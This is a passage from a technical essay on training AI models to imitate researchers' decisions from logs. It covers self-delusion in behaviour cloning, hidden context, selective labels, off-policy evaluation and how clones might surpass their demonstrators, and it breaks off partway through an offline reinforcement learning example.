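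In one of their experiments, a player repeatedly chooses among five options and gets unreliable feedback on whether the choice was right. The expert knows the right option from the start. The method that took account of its own choices matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Plain cloning matched the expert in some settings, but in others it picked an option at random and repeated it, so it was right in only one game out of five, even after 2,000 rounds of feedback. A small change in the reliability of the feedback could determine whether cloning succeeded or failed. In simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, giving the clone its last five steps made it perform worse, although those steps contained clues about the target.

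A laboratory therefore can't assume that a clone will discover hidden information just because the evidence turns up in its input.

### Mistaking its own choice for the expert's

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why a clone can ignore such evidence. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of her choices learns that she opens each box half the time and always gets the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, then predicts a prize with certainty because every opened box in the records held one. The correct probability is one half. The paper calls this error self-delusion because the model treats its own guess as evidence of what the expert knew.

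They compare two ways to update on what has happened. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the observation that followed. A model that treats its own action as the expert's uses

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor, P(a | θ), is the chance that the expert would take action a if θ were true. It belongs in the product when the expert acted. When the model acted without knowing θ, the factor must be dropped, leaving P(θ) × P(o | θ, a), because the model should learn from the results of its actions but not from having chosen them.

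The middle factor can outweigh the results. In Ortega and colleagues' simulation with five slot machines, the expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model starts with no information about which machine is best, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss counts 3 to 1 against machine 3 compared with any other machine. But the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, which counts 6 to 1 in favour. After losing, it therefore rates machine 3 twice as likely to be the best as any other. In one run the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. When they removed the middle factor, the model tried more machines and found the best one in all three runs.

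A research clone can do the same. Suppose it keeps the first spiking run on a dataset, which it does 55% of the time. The researcher kept a spiking run only when she knew the data were clean, and she then kept every later run on that dataset. The clone's history now looks like one of hers, so it keeps the next run too, however many spikes follow. The chance of a bug rises to 73% and then 90%, but the clone continues as if it were zero. The effect would be worse for a model that is given its earlier decisions but not their results, since it would have no other evidence.

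This resembles Sinha and colleagues' finding that language models make more mistakes when their history contains mistakes. But the model could see all the relevant information in their running-total task, so the cause there must be different.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy, like DAgger, needs an expert who can say what she would have done after the model has made its own choices. With only old logs, the problem starts as soon as the model's choice differs from the recorded one, because the rest of that record no longer shows what would have happened. Switching to another project in which someone made the model's choice doesn't help, since that researcher may have known something different. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions." They stress that the problem would remain even if the log contained every possible sequence of events. In 2021 they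 called it an open problem and said a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden facts could be.

Swamy and colleagues also doubt remedies that use only recorded data, including Wen and colleagues' method for the copycat problem. They argue that a learner has to interact with the environment to avoid these errors reliably, so it is hard to give strong guarantees for these methods.

### Confidence without knowledge

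Leo Gao argues in the Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that when the expert knows more than the clone, the clone in effect guesses the missing information and then acts as confidently as if it had observed it. In the data-bug example, a clone that drops 45% of spiking runs in effect tosses a slightly biased coin to decide whether there is a bug, then does what the researcher would do if she knew.

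The 45% figure is exactly right as a forecast of the researcher's behaviour, but it makes a bad policy because someone who doesn't know whether there is a bug should find out. Suppose inspecting the data takes half a day, and each wrong decision to drop or keep a run wastes four days. Over the 40 spiking runs, the clone makes about 20 wrong decisions and wastes about 79 days. Inspecting all 40 datasets would take 20 days. But the clone has no examples of inspecting, because the researcher already knew the answer and never needed to inspect anything.

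Gao thinks the worst feature of this failure is that it is silent. If the clone's builders forget to supply a fact, the clone doesn't request it or flag that it is missing. The problem can also occur when the clone has the same information as the researcher. An experienced researcher might skip a repeat run after seeing at a glance that the gap between two loss curves is too large to be noise. A clone of that researcher will skip the repeat run just as often, even if it is worse at judging curves.

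A clone that knows more than the expert fails in the opposite way. It might recognise the bug from the loss curve, then still spend half a day on the test she would have run, because she ran such tests in the logs. It would then act only on what she would have known. This is less dangerous than false confidence, but it wastes time and makes the clone look less capable than it is.

Reinforcement learning pushes a model to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, since either one lowers its reward. Gao cautions that a good reward is hard to define, and a model trained with cloning and then reinforcement learning could have the problems of either method. In research, rewarding results also requires running experiments, which imitating logs avoids.

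### Budgets, deadlines, remarks and equipment

A log can omit many ordinary facts that affect both a researcher's choice and how her project turns out.

| Hidden fact | What the clone may learn from it | Whether the log gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| A budget of eight processors for a month | To choose small runs, even with far more computing power | Often, through the size of earlier runs |
| Results due on Friday | To restart after a spike without inspecting the data | Perhaps, if the entries have dates |
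| A hallway remark that a dataset is full of duplicates | To abandon promising runs for no visible reason | Only if the duplicates affect later results |
| A laboratory without a certain instrument | To avoid the method that needs it | Not if every log comes from that laboratory |

The budget is the easiest of these to infer, since it usually stays fixed and affects nearly every entry. The remark is the hardest, because it may affect a single decision and leave no record, so a longer history doesn't help. Air Street Press notes that in biology much of the reasoning happens in hallways, at lab benches and in chat threads, while the results arrive weeks later somewhere else. Researchers who work through an AI coding tool leave a fuller record, because the discussion and the results are in the same place. Code histories fall in between. Gong and colleagues keep only decisions that show up in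 a project's code, so if a conversation persuaded a researcher never to start an experiment, their data won't include that decision.

Missing equipment causes a different problem. Air Street Press gives the example of a laboratory that never used cryo-EM, a method for imaging frozen molecules, because it didn't own the microscope. A model trained on that laboratory's records would learn that cryo-EM is rarely the right choice. This is correct for that laboratory but wrong for one that has the microscope, and no one could tell that from the original logs. Training on logs from many laboratories would help only if the model could identify which of them had the microscope.

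### Could a large model infer the missing context?

A large language model can interpret a log using what it learned in training. It may recognise a conference deadline from the dates, or estimate the budget from a settings file that lists eight processors. Its training text also covers data bugs and the loss spikes they can cause. Ortega and colleagues accept that self-delusion hardly matters when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. The theorems are about information missing from the clone's input, and a capable model may infer much more from the same input than a small one would.

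A model could also learn to investigate. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that models trained only on recorded behaviour can learn strategies for discovering causes and use them later when they can act, particularly if the training data include explanations. Some researchers in the logs won't have heard about the data bug and will have inspected the data, so a clone could learn from them. But if they make up half of the researchers and inspect after every spike, a clone that can't tell them apart from those who knew about the bug will inspect after only half of its spikes. According to the paper, hidden common causes also remain a challenge for passive learners, and models that practise acting are likely to develop more robust strategies.

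The reply is probably right about budgets and deadlines, which tend to leave several clues. The reply is much weaker for the hallway remark. In the data-bug example, the spike is the only clue, so a model of any size would drop 45% of spiking runs. How much research resembles that example is an empirical question.

Developers could test whether larger models infer the missing context by using decisions whose hidden reasons later became known, such as a bug that the team eventually documented. They would train one clone on the log as it stood when the researcher decided, and another on the same log with the missing fact added. In the data-bug example, adding the fact would raise the best possible score on the cloning objective from −36.3 to 0 over the 100 runs. If the gap between the two clones shrank as the models got larger, the larger models would be inferring the context. The developers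 would have to remove all later entries from the input, because otherwise the model could read about the bug fix.

Self-delusion appears only when a clone acts on its own earlier choices, so predicting the researcher well wouldn't be enough. A second test could have the clone run pairs of projects to the end. Both projects in a pair would look the same at the start, but one would have a planted bug. A clone that handles missing information well should inspect the data in both projects when a spike appears, then drop only the run with the bug. The developers could also change the stated budget from eight processors to 800, and nothing else. A clone that had learned why researchers chose small runs would plan larger ones.

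## Can a log show whether a choice was a good one?

Even if a model trained to imitate a researcher had every fact she had and predicted her choices perfectly, it would still be unclear whether those choices were good. If she considered five experiments and ran one, the log doesn't show how the other four would have turned out, so nobody can tell from it whether she picked the best.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, so defendants in jail have no label, meaning no recorded outcome. The released defendants aren't a random sample either, because judges try to release the ones they trust. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, faced this problem when they compared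 an algorithm with judges, because the judges' earlier decisions had determined which outcomes could be observed. The problem still affects AI evaluation. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is meant to improve.

### Why cloning never runs into the problem

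Suppose a log records 100 similar loss spikes. The laboratory lowered the learning rate 95 times, which fixed the problem in 38 cases, and inspected the data five times, which fixed it in three. The best possible clone gives lowering the learning rate a probability of 0.95 and inspecting the data a probability of 0.05. The best clone would be exactly the same if inspecting the data had worked all five times and lowering the learning rate had never worked, because the cloning objective measures only how closely the clone matches the recorded choices.

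De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that predicting human decisions involves no selective labels, since every case has a recorded decision. Developers can therefore test a clone on decisions held back from training. But the clone could score perfectly on that test no matter which outcomes are missing or what they would have been.

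Training a model to predict outcomes instead brings the problem back. The model learns how often experiments that researchers chose to run succeed, which is different from how often proposed experiments would succeed. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this difference using records from a child-maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. They partly simulated the labels so that they knew the right answer for reports the workers had confidently set aside. A model trained only on the investigated reports did badly on the others, and its results on the investigated reports did not reveal this.

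De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts where they agree. If workers would almost never investigate a certain kind of report, it is labeled in the training data as not needing investigation. That is often reasonable for experienced call workers. In research, the same rule would label every experiment that nobody tries as bad, including good ones that everybody overlooks. De-Arteaga and colleagues themselves list shared misconceptions among experts as a risk for later work.

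### Estimating how another policy would have done

An analyst who does use the outcomes can estimate how well a different policy would have performed. The usual tool is the inverse-propensity estimator. In the notation of the earlier sections, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write it as:

V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | hᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | hᵢ)] × rᵢ, added up over the logged decisions i = 1, …, n

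Here n is the number of logged decisions, hᵢ is the situation at decision i, aᵢ is the option the laboratory chose, and rᵢ is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The laboratory's policy is π₀, and π₀(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the propensity, the probability that the laboratory would choose that option in that situation. V̂(π) is the estimated average outcome of π, the policy being evaluated. The fraction gives more weight to choices that π would make more often than the laboratory did.

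To evaluate a policy of always inspecting the data, the analyst gives each B decision a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each A decision a weight of 0. The three B successes add up to 60, which is divided by 100 to give an estimate of 0.6. For a policy that picks A and B equally often, the weights are 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 for A and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for B, and the estimate is 0.5. The three B successes contribute 0.3 of that 0.5, although there are 41 successes in total.

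So the estimates depend heavily on five cases. B succeeded in three of the five, but the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. The interval for A is about 30% to 51%, so we can't tell from the log which option is better. Estimating B's success rate to within ten percentage points either way would take roughly 90 trials. A laboratory that picks B 5% of the time would need about 1,800 spikes to collect them.

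Longer projects make this much worse. Suppose the policy being evaluated makes five unusual choices in a row, each of which the laboratory makes 5% of the time. Only one project in 3.2 million would follow that path, and its outcome would get a weight of 3.2 million. Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance of weighting methods grows exponentially with the number of successive decisions, and they restrict their study to single decisions.

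### Options the laboratory never chose

The estimator also needs overlap, which Sachdeva and colleagues call full support. In any situation where π might choose an option, the laboratory must have had some chance of choosing it too. Suppose the laboratory never tried option C, switching to a different optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the model). If π always chooses C, every weight is zero, so the estimate is zero however long the log is.

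How good that zero makes C look depends on how the analyst scores outcomes. If successes score 1 and failures 0, C looks as bad as an option that always fails. If successes score 0 and failures −1, A gets −0.6, B gets −0.4 and C still gets 0, which is now the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that a method which picks the policy with the highest estimate can choose a much worse policy for this reason. In one of their examples, it may pick a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data, because the worse policy chooses untried options 60% of the time.

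They tested three ways to handle options with no logged outcomes: forbidding them, guessing their outcomes, and limiting how often the new policy may choose them. They found the limit particularly effective. Staying close to the log is sensible for a recommendation service that already works well. A laboratory looking for better research judgment has more to lose, since the experiment it wants to find may be one that nobody has tried. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from logged outcomes, also lacks outcomes for untried options.

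Asking a judge to grade the untried options doesn't settle whether the choice was a good one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind study of 26 pairs of research ideas. In ten pairs, a judge who read only the final text preferred an untested rewrite to the version that had been carried out, and letting the judge look up literature didn't prevent this. Li and Chen take the result as a reason to evaluate an idea together with its history. But nobody tested the rewrites, so we don't know how many of those ten preferences were mistaken.

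### When the rare choices were special cases

The interval of 15% to 95% is valid only if the five spikes where the researcher chose B were typical of all 100, and they probably weren't. A colleague may have warned her about those datasets, as in the data-bug example, and B's success rate on them would then be a poor guide to how well it works on ordinary spikes.

This also makes the propensities unreliable. Laboratories don't record how likely they were to make each choice, so an analyst has to estimate it. A clone's output is such an estimate, and De-Arteaga and colleagues use a model of the human decisions in the same way. In this example the clone would assign B a 5% chance at every spike. But the researcher was certain to choose B after a warning and certain not to without one, so there was no overlap, although the log appears to show some.

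Without an assumption about why she chose B, the analyst can only give a range for each option's success rate. B succeeded in three of the 100 cases, failed in two and has no outcome in 95, so its success rate over all 100 spikes could be anything from 3% to 98%. For A, which has only five missing outcomes, the range is 38% to 43%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same distinction for algorithms that might replace human decision-makers. If the person saw facts that the data omit, the analyst can get only a range. A single figure requires that outcomes be missing at random among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case had a real chance of receiving an outcome.

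Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. Lakkaraju and colleagues use them in a method called contraction to compare a model with human decision-makers, even when the humans acted on unrecorded facts. A research version might start from a laboratory that runs nearly every experiment its staff propose. A model could choose half of those experiments, all of which have results, and an analyst could compare its success rate with that of a laboratory that runs only half of its proposals. But the two laboratories would need similar proposals. Courts can come close to this when they assign cases to whichever judge is available, whereas researchers pick projects that suit them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses such differences, and describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong.

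### Good decisions with bad results

Even a complete set of outcomes wouldn't show whether a decision was good. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that an outcome usually depends on uncertain events the decision-maker doesn't control. A choice can also look poor merely because someone scores it using information the decision-maker didn't have.

Suppose an experiment takes ten days of computing time and has a 30% chance of saving 100 days later. Running it is a good choice because it gains 20 days on average, even though it fails 70% of the time. A second experiment takes just as long but has only a 5% chance of saving 100 days, so it loses five days on average and is a poor choice. If researchers run 100 of each, the log will contain about 30 successes from the good choice and five from the poor one.

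The sound bet is six times as likely to succeed as the poor one, so training only on the successes would raise the share of sound bets from 50% to 86%. Outcomes are therefore informative across many decisions, but much less so about a single decision. This is especially true of a failure, because the poor bet is only 1.4 times as likely to fail as the sound one. A researcher who takes many sensible risks will leave a log full of failures that look much like anyone else's.

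Luck also comes from the random seed, the number that determines a run's random elements, such as the model's starting values and the order of its data. Suppose ten settings are equally good, with an average loss of 3.20, and changing the seed typically shifts a run's loss by 0.02. A researcher who runs each setting once and keeps the best will see a loss of about 3.17 on average. Her log will show a choice followed by an improvement of 0.03, although the choice made no difference. Repeating the runs with new seeds would reveal this, but it wouldn't help with the ten-day experiment, where the uncertainty is about whether the idea works at all.

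Helzner considers outcomes a fair measure of decisions only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision-maker has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. He proposes checking instead whether someone's choices are consistent with each other, given a stated standard such as maximising expected benefit. In the example above, a researcher who believed the 5% figure and ran that experiment anyway would fail this test, even if the experiment succeeded. The test can identify some bad decisions, but passing it doesn't show that a decision was good, because someone with badly mistaken beliefs could also pass.

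The recorded outcome may also measure the wrong thing. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the call workers were considering other harms besides the one in the data, which was whether a child later went into care. Similarly, a researcher may accept a slightly higher loss to learn why a method works, and if her choice is scored by final loss, it will count as a mistake.

### Labels that record survival

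Some research datasets attach an outcome to each decision, but that outcome can be easy to misread. Gong and colleagues had a language model label the outcome of every decision they extracted from code histories. Of the 13,271 decisions, 76.3% were labeled "retained", meaning they were still in effect at the end of the history, 12.1% "superseded", meaning they were later replaced, and 11.5% "abandoned", meaning they disappeared without a clear successor.

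These labels describe what happened to a piece of code. "Retained" is the default when there is no evidence that anyone dropped the decision, so a poor choice that nobody revisited counts as retained. In the loss-spike project, the learning rate of 0.0003 would get this label even though the researcher never checked whether it had stopped the spike. If she wrote a test that correctly identified corrupted data, then deleted it because she no longer needed it, her decision would count as abandoned. The extraction process discards notebook outputs and the contents of log files, so nobody can correct the labels by looking up the results.

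The choice of projects also filters the data. Gong and colleagues began with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and ended with 599 usable histories, all from projects that produced an accepted paper. Suppose 100 projects take a risky approach and 20 of them lead to accepted papers, while 100 others take a safe approach and 80 do. A dataset selected this way would contain 20 risky projects and 80 safe ones, all of them successful. A clone would learn to choose the safe approach 80% of the time, although researchers chose the two equally often. That preference reflects real information about which projects lead to accepted papers, but it would be the same if each risky success were ten times as valuable as a safe one.

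Records that people write afterwards have further problems. According to Li and Chen, papers rarely give the order of events, only the researchers know their reasons, and people have limited access to their own past reasoning. Code versions and experiment logs can confirm the order and the evidence, but nothing can confirm the reasons. Once the restarted run has passed step 9,000, the researcher may sincerely write that the learning rate was too high, when she had been guessing. Li and Chen therefore recommend recording a project while it is under way. *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (2026) suggests that records of failed work could counter both hindsight and the impression that only successful approaches existed. Its researchers kept such a record of an abandoned attempt to use language-processing software to find starting points in their project notes.

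### What a better record would contain

An essay from Air Street Press, which belongs to Nathan Benaich's investment firm, proposes recording six fields for each decision. The essay reports no test of the scheme, but the fields fit the statistical problems well. Entry 2 of the loss-spike project, with some invented details added, illustrates this.

| Field | Entry 2, filled in | What it makes possible |
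|---|---|---|
| Evidence available at the time | Loss curve up to step 9,000, data not inspected | Judging the choice by what she knew |
| Candidates considered | Lower the learning rate, inspect the data, drop the run | Seeing which outcomes are missing |
| Expected result, confidence and cost of each | For the lower rate, a 70% chance of passing step 9,000 at a cost of one hour, with similar figures for the others | Checking her forecasts and weighing the options |
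| Choice and reason | Lower the rate, because it is cheapest to try | Checking whether the choice fits her own figures |
| What happened | The run passed step 9,000 | Scoring the forecast |
| How her view changed | Now 60% sure that the rate was to blame | Checking what she concluded from the result |

The forecasts do most to separate judgment from luck. If a researcher gives 50 experiments a 30% chance each and about 15 succeed, her estimates were sound even though most of the experiments failed. She has to write the estimates down before the results arrive, and date them to prove it. Air Street Press compares this practice with Registered Reports, a publishing format in which reviewers approve a study's plan before the data exist. A Registered Report fixes a single plan, but a decision record also has to include any changes to the plan.

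An experiment's failure doesn't by itself show that the hypothesis was wrong. According to Air Street Press, a review of 234 negative studies in leading medical journals found that only 30% discussed statistical power, the chance that a study would detect a real effect. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the study was too small. Similarly, a new machine learning method may fail in its only run because the learning rate was badly chosen.

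The weighting methods need one more field, missing from the essay's list, that records whether judgment or a random draw selected the option, and with what probability. Air Street Press warns that people who know that someone will score their records may start writing for the score, and it would rather they spend ten minutes recording each decision honestly than an hour writing to impress.

### Running the second choice

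Better records of the candidates still don't show how the rejected ones would have turned out. To learn some of those outcomes, a laboratory has to pay for experiments it would otherwise have skipped. Air Street Press suggests sometimes running the second choice when both options are plausible, perhaps with a small part of a grant reserved for this purpose.

The statistical papers add that chance should decide when to do this. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes that giving every option at least a small probability of being chosen ensures overlap. Suppose a random draw replaces the researcher's first choice with her second in 20% of decisions. Over 100 decisions, about 20 second choices get a result, and the analyst knows that each had exactly a 20% chance of being tried. If 12 of the 20 succeed, the 95% interval is 36% to 81%. The interval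 is still wide, but because the draw was random, the researcher can't have saved her second choices for unusual cases. If first choices succeed 70% of the time and second choices 60%, the random draw results in about two fewer successes per 100 decisions.

Trials of second choices are usually more informative than trials of random ones. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend and a new policy that would choose among the best ten. Collecting 1,000 observations on the ten items that looked best, according to imperfect estimates, gave as accurate an evaluation as 100,000 observations spread over all the items. They show that when the new policy and the success rates are both known, the best plan is to try each option in proportion to the new policy's probability of choosing it times the square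 root of its success rate. If the new policy would choose two experiments equally often, and they succeed 64% and 16% of the time, the laboratory should run the first twice as often. Spreading trials evenly is the safest plan only when nothing is known about the new policy or the success rates. The old log can also reduce the number of new trials needed. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) relies on logged outcomes for the options the log covers and keeps new trials for the others.

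Douglas and colleagues assume that each recommendation gets an immediate response, which is rare in research. Some laboratories come fairly close. Air Street Press describes a robotic chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, using earlier results to choose later experiments, and found mixtures six times more active than those it started with. At 86 experiments a day, trying a few second choices takes very little time. Short training runs on small models are similarly quick, so a machine learning laboratory could learn a good deal about how well it handles loss spikes this way. Trying a second choice of research problem, however, might take a year. The scheme also covers only options that somebody thought of, so it can't show whether the best experiment was missing from the list.

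## Can a clone do better than the researchers it copies?

Chess models trained to imitate recorded games have played better than any of the players they learned from, which seems surprising because a perfect clone would make the same choices as its demonstrators. A laboratory would want a research clone to surpass its researchers too, since one that only matched them would save them work without improving their choices. Some ways of surpassing the demonstrators need only their recorded choices, others also need the results of those choices, and the most powerful need new experiments.

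### Averaging out mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games. They trained each model only on games by players rated below a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The input was the moves as text, without the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. The 1000 and 1300 models still reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The 1500 model didn't surpass the players it was trained on.

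The improvement depended on a setting called the temperature, which controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At temperature 1, the model picks each option as often as it predicts the demonstrators would. At a lower temperature τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours the most likely option. For the clone that learned to lower the learning rate at 60% of loss spikes, inspect the data at 30% and drop the run at 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes those shares to 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature near zero, the clone lowers the learning rate almost every time.

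At temperature 1, the clone can't outperform its best demonstrator on average. Zhang and colleagues assume that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the choice in any situation, so the clone's average result is the average of the demonstrators' results. Near temperature zero, the clone instead makes the choice with the most support, as if the demonstrators had voted. Weak chess players blunder in different ways, so a good move can get more votes than any single blunder.

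A clone can outperform a researcher even if it copies only her, provided her mistakes are random. If she makes the right choice 70% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random, a clone sampled near temperature zero will always make the right choice.

In chess, most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few important positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by the chess engine Stockfish, by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The model also played Stockfish's preferred move about 30% of the time, up from 23%, so it was still far from the best play.

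Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its training data had too little variety. In common positions, moves varied less in the data capped at 1500 than in the data with lower caps. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't seem to resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

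### A vote among researchers

Suppose 25 researchers independently judge whether a loss spike comes from the learning rate or the data, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 13 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, added up over k = 13, …, 25 ≈ 0.85

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k researchers out of 25. If each researcher is right only 40% of the time, swapping 0.6 and 0.4 in the sum gives 0.15.

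| Researchers voting | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting therefore helps on questions that most researchers get right and hurts on questions that most get wrong. A clone near temperature zero might always run a baseline, because most researchers usually run one. But suppose five of the 25 researchers have worked out that a certain kind of spike comes from corrupted files, so they inspect the data, while the other 20 lower the learning rate. At temperature 1 the clone inspects the data at one such spike in five, and near zero it never does. Lowering the temperature removes a minority's insights along with its blunders, because both are rare choices and a log without results gives no way to tell them apart.

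The calculation also assumes that researchers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they learn from the same supervisors and read the same papers. If the 25 researchers come from five laboratories and everyone within a laboratory thinks alike, there are only five independent votes, and the majority is right 68% of the time.

Fashion has a similar effect. Suppose it favors the right answer on three-quarters of questions, where each researcher is right 70% of the time, and the wrong answer on the rest, where each is right 30% of the time. Each researcher is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of 25 is right only about 74% of the time. Adding more researchers could not raise that above 75%. Logs from AI agents that all run on the same model would probably have this problem too.

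Research situations also rarely repeat exactly. Most chess positions after about move 15 were unique in Zhang and colleagues' data, so the model had to treat similar positions as alike. A research clone has to do the same with loss spikes. If it groups spikes by the shape of the curve when they really differ in the training data, it will combine decisions that researchers made about different problems.

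### Combining specialists

Demonstrators can also know different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess work by distinguishing three ways a clone can surpass its demonstrators: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. To test these, they invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained language models on the text.

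Skill denoising is the voting effect from the chess experiment. Each simulated expert had correct beliefs about a fixed share of the facts and random wrong beliefs about the rest. When that share was 20%, a model trained on 100 experts still answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. Voting helped because there were many possible wrong answers, so 20 votes for the truth could beat 80 votes scattered among them. The truth would lose if 30 of those 80 experts shared one misconception. In the table above, a group of researchers who are usually wrong does worse by voting because there are only two possible answers, so everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

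Skill selection can overcome shared misconceptions if people write more about what they know. For two demonstrators, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the clone can beat both at temperature 1 only if

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

In each situation, rₐ and r_b are the average results the two researchers would get, and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the records. E is the average over the test situations. The condition means that whoever does better in a situation should tend to supply more of the records about it.

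Suppose one researcher specialises in optimisers and another in data. Each makes the right choice 90% of the time in her own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so each averages 60% across both. If each supplies 80% of the records in her own field, the clone is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, which is better than either researcher. If they supply equal numbers of records in both fields, the clone is right only 60% of the time. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on enough specialists came close to perfect accuracy even when each specialist knew only 1% of the facts.

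Research logs probably meet this condition in some areas and not in others. People who work on image models will supply most of the records about image models. But everyone who trains a model gets loss spikes, so a person who understands corrupted data well may supply only a small share of the records about loss spikes.

Skill generalisation means answering a question that no single demonstrator could. For example, one laboratory might know that a dataset contains thousands of copies of the same page, and another might know that repeated pages cause loss spikes. A clone trained on both laboratories' logs might connect the two facts. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that required two facts known to different experts. Their model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names appeared together. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised this to 37%. Letting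 the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, though Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the task into skill selection, because some expert knows each step.

This is the most promising of the three for research, because new ideas often combine known ones. It is also the hardest, and the test only required looking up two facts in a row. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", which a researcher needs when none of the required facts is in anyone's log.

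### Copying only the successes

Results can help separate a rare insight from a rare blunder. The simplest way to use them is filtered cloning, which trains only on the projects with the best results. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, point out that filtering throws away data for no benefit if the demonstrators were all experts, but may remove enough bad examples to be worthwhile if they varied in skill.

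Return-conditioned cloning trains on every project and labels each record with the project's final result, so the model learns which choices tend to accompany which results. The user then asks for a high result, and the model makes the choices that accompanied high results in the log. Decision Transformer, from 2021, is a well-known example.

Both methods can select for luck rather than skill. Suppose a log contains 200 decisions, half to run a safe experiment that always saves five days of later work, and half to run a gamble that saves 20 days one time in ten and otherwise saves nothing. The ten best results in the log all come from the gamble. A clone trained on the top 5% of records will therefore always gamble, and so will a clone asked to save 20 days. Both will save two days on average, while the safe experiment would save five.

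Filtering whole projects by their final results also discards the good decisions made in failed ones. A researcher may find the cause of a spike in an afternoon before an unrelated mistake ruins the project. Her method of finding the cause is worth copying, but the filter would remove it.

### Learning from ranked projects

Sometimes people can say which of two projects went better without being able to put a number on either. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, developed a method called T-REX that learns from such rankings. A neural network gives each situation a score, and training adjusts the scores until better demonstrations have higher totals. If two demonstrations have totals J₁ and J₂, the network's probability that the second is better is

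P(second is better) = exp(J₂) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂))

Totals of 1 and 2, for instance, give the second demonstration a 73% chance of being better. Training raises the probabilities that agree with the ranking. A second model then uses reinforcement learning to maximize its total.

This can produce better behavior than the demonstrations show because the scores have to reflect what made some demonstrations better than others. If faster runners always rank higher, the network can learn that speed is good, and the second model can be trained to aim for speeds beyond any in the demonstrations. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce the demonstrator's weaknesses. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from a program early in its own training and used only the worst ones.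 Across the robot tasks and Atari games they tested, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

A laboratory could rank its old projects in the same way. But if projects that used more computing power usually ranked higher, the network could learn to reward computing power, and the second model would then propose ever larger runs. The second model also has to practise, which in research means running real experiments.

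### Joining good parts of different projects

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded results without any new practice. It estimates a value Q(h, a) for taking action a in situation h and then making the best later choices it can identify. When an action has immediate payoff r and leads to situation h′, the basic rule is

Q(h, a) = r + the highest value of Q(h′, a′) over the next actions a′

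When the outcome depends on chance, the method averages over the situations that might follow. It would therefore rate the gamble described above at two days and the safe experiment at five.

The rule also lets it combine parts of different projects, which researchers call stitching. Suppose a working model is worth 20 points and each day of work costs one. Two projects hit the same loss spike:

- In the first, a researcher inspects the data for half a day and finds the corrupted file, but she leaves it in place and the project fails. Her total is −0.5.
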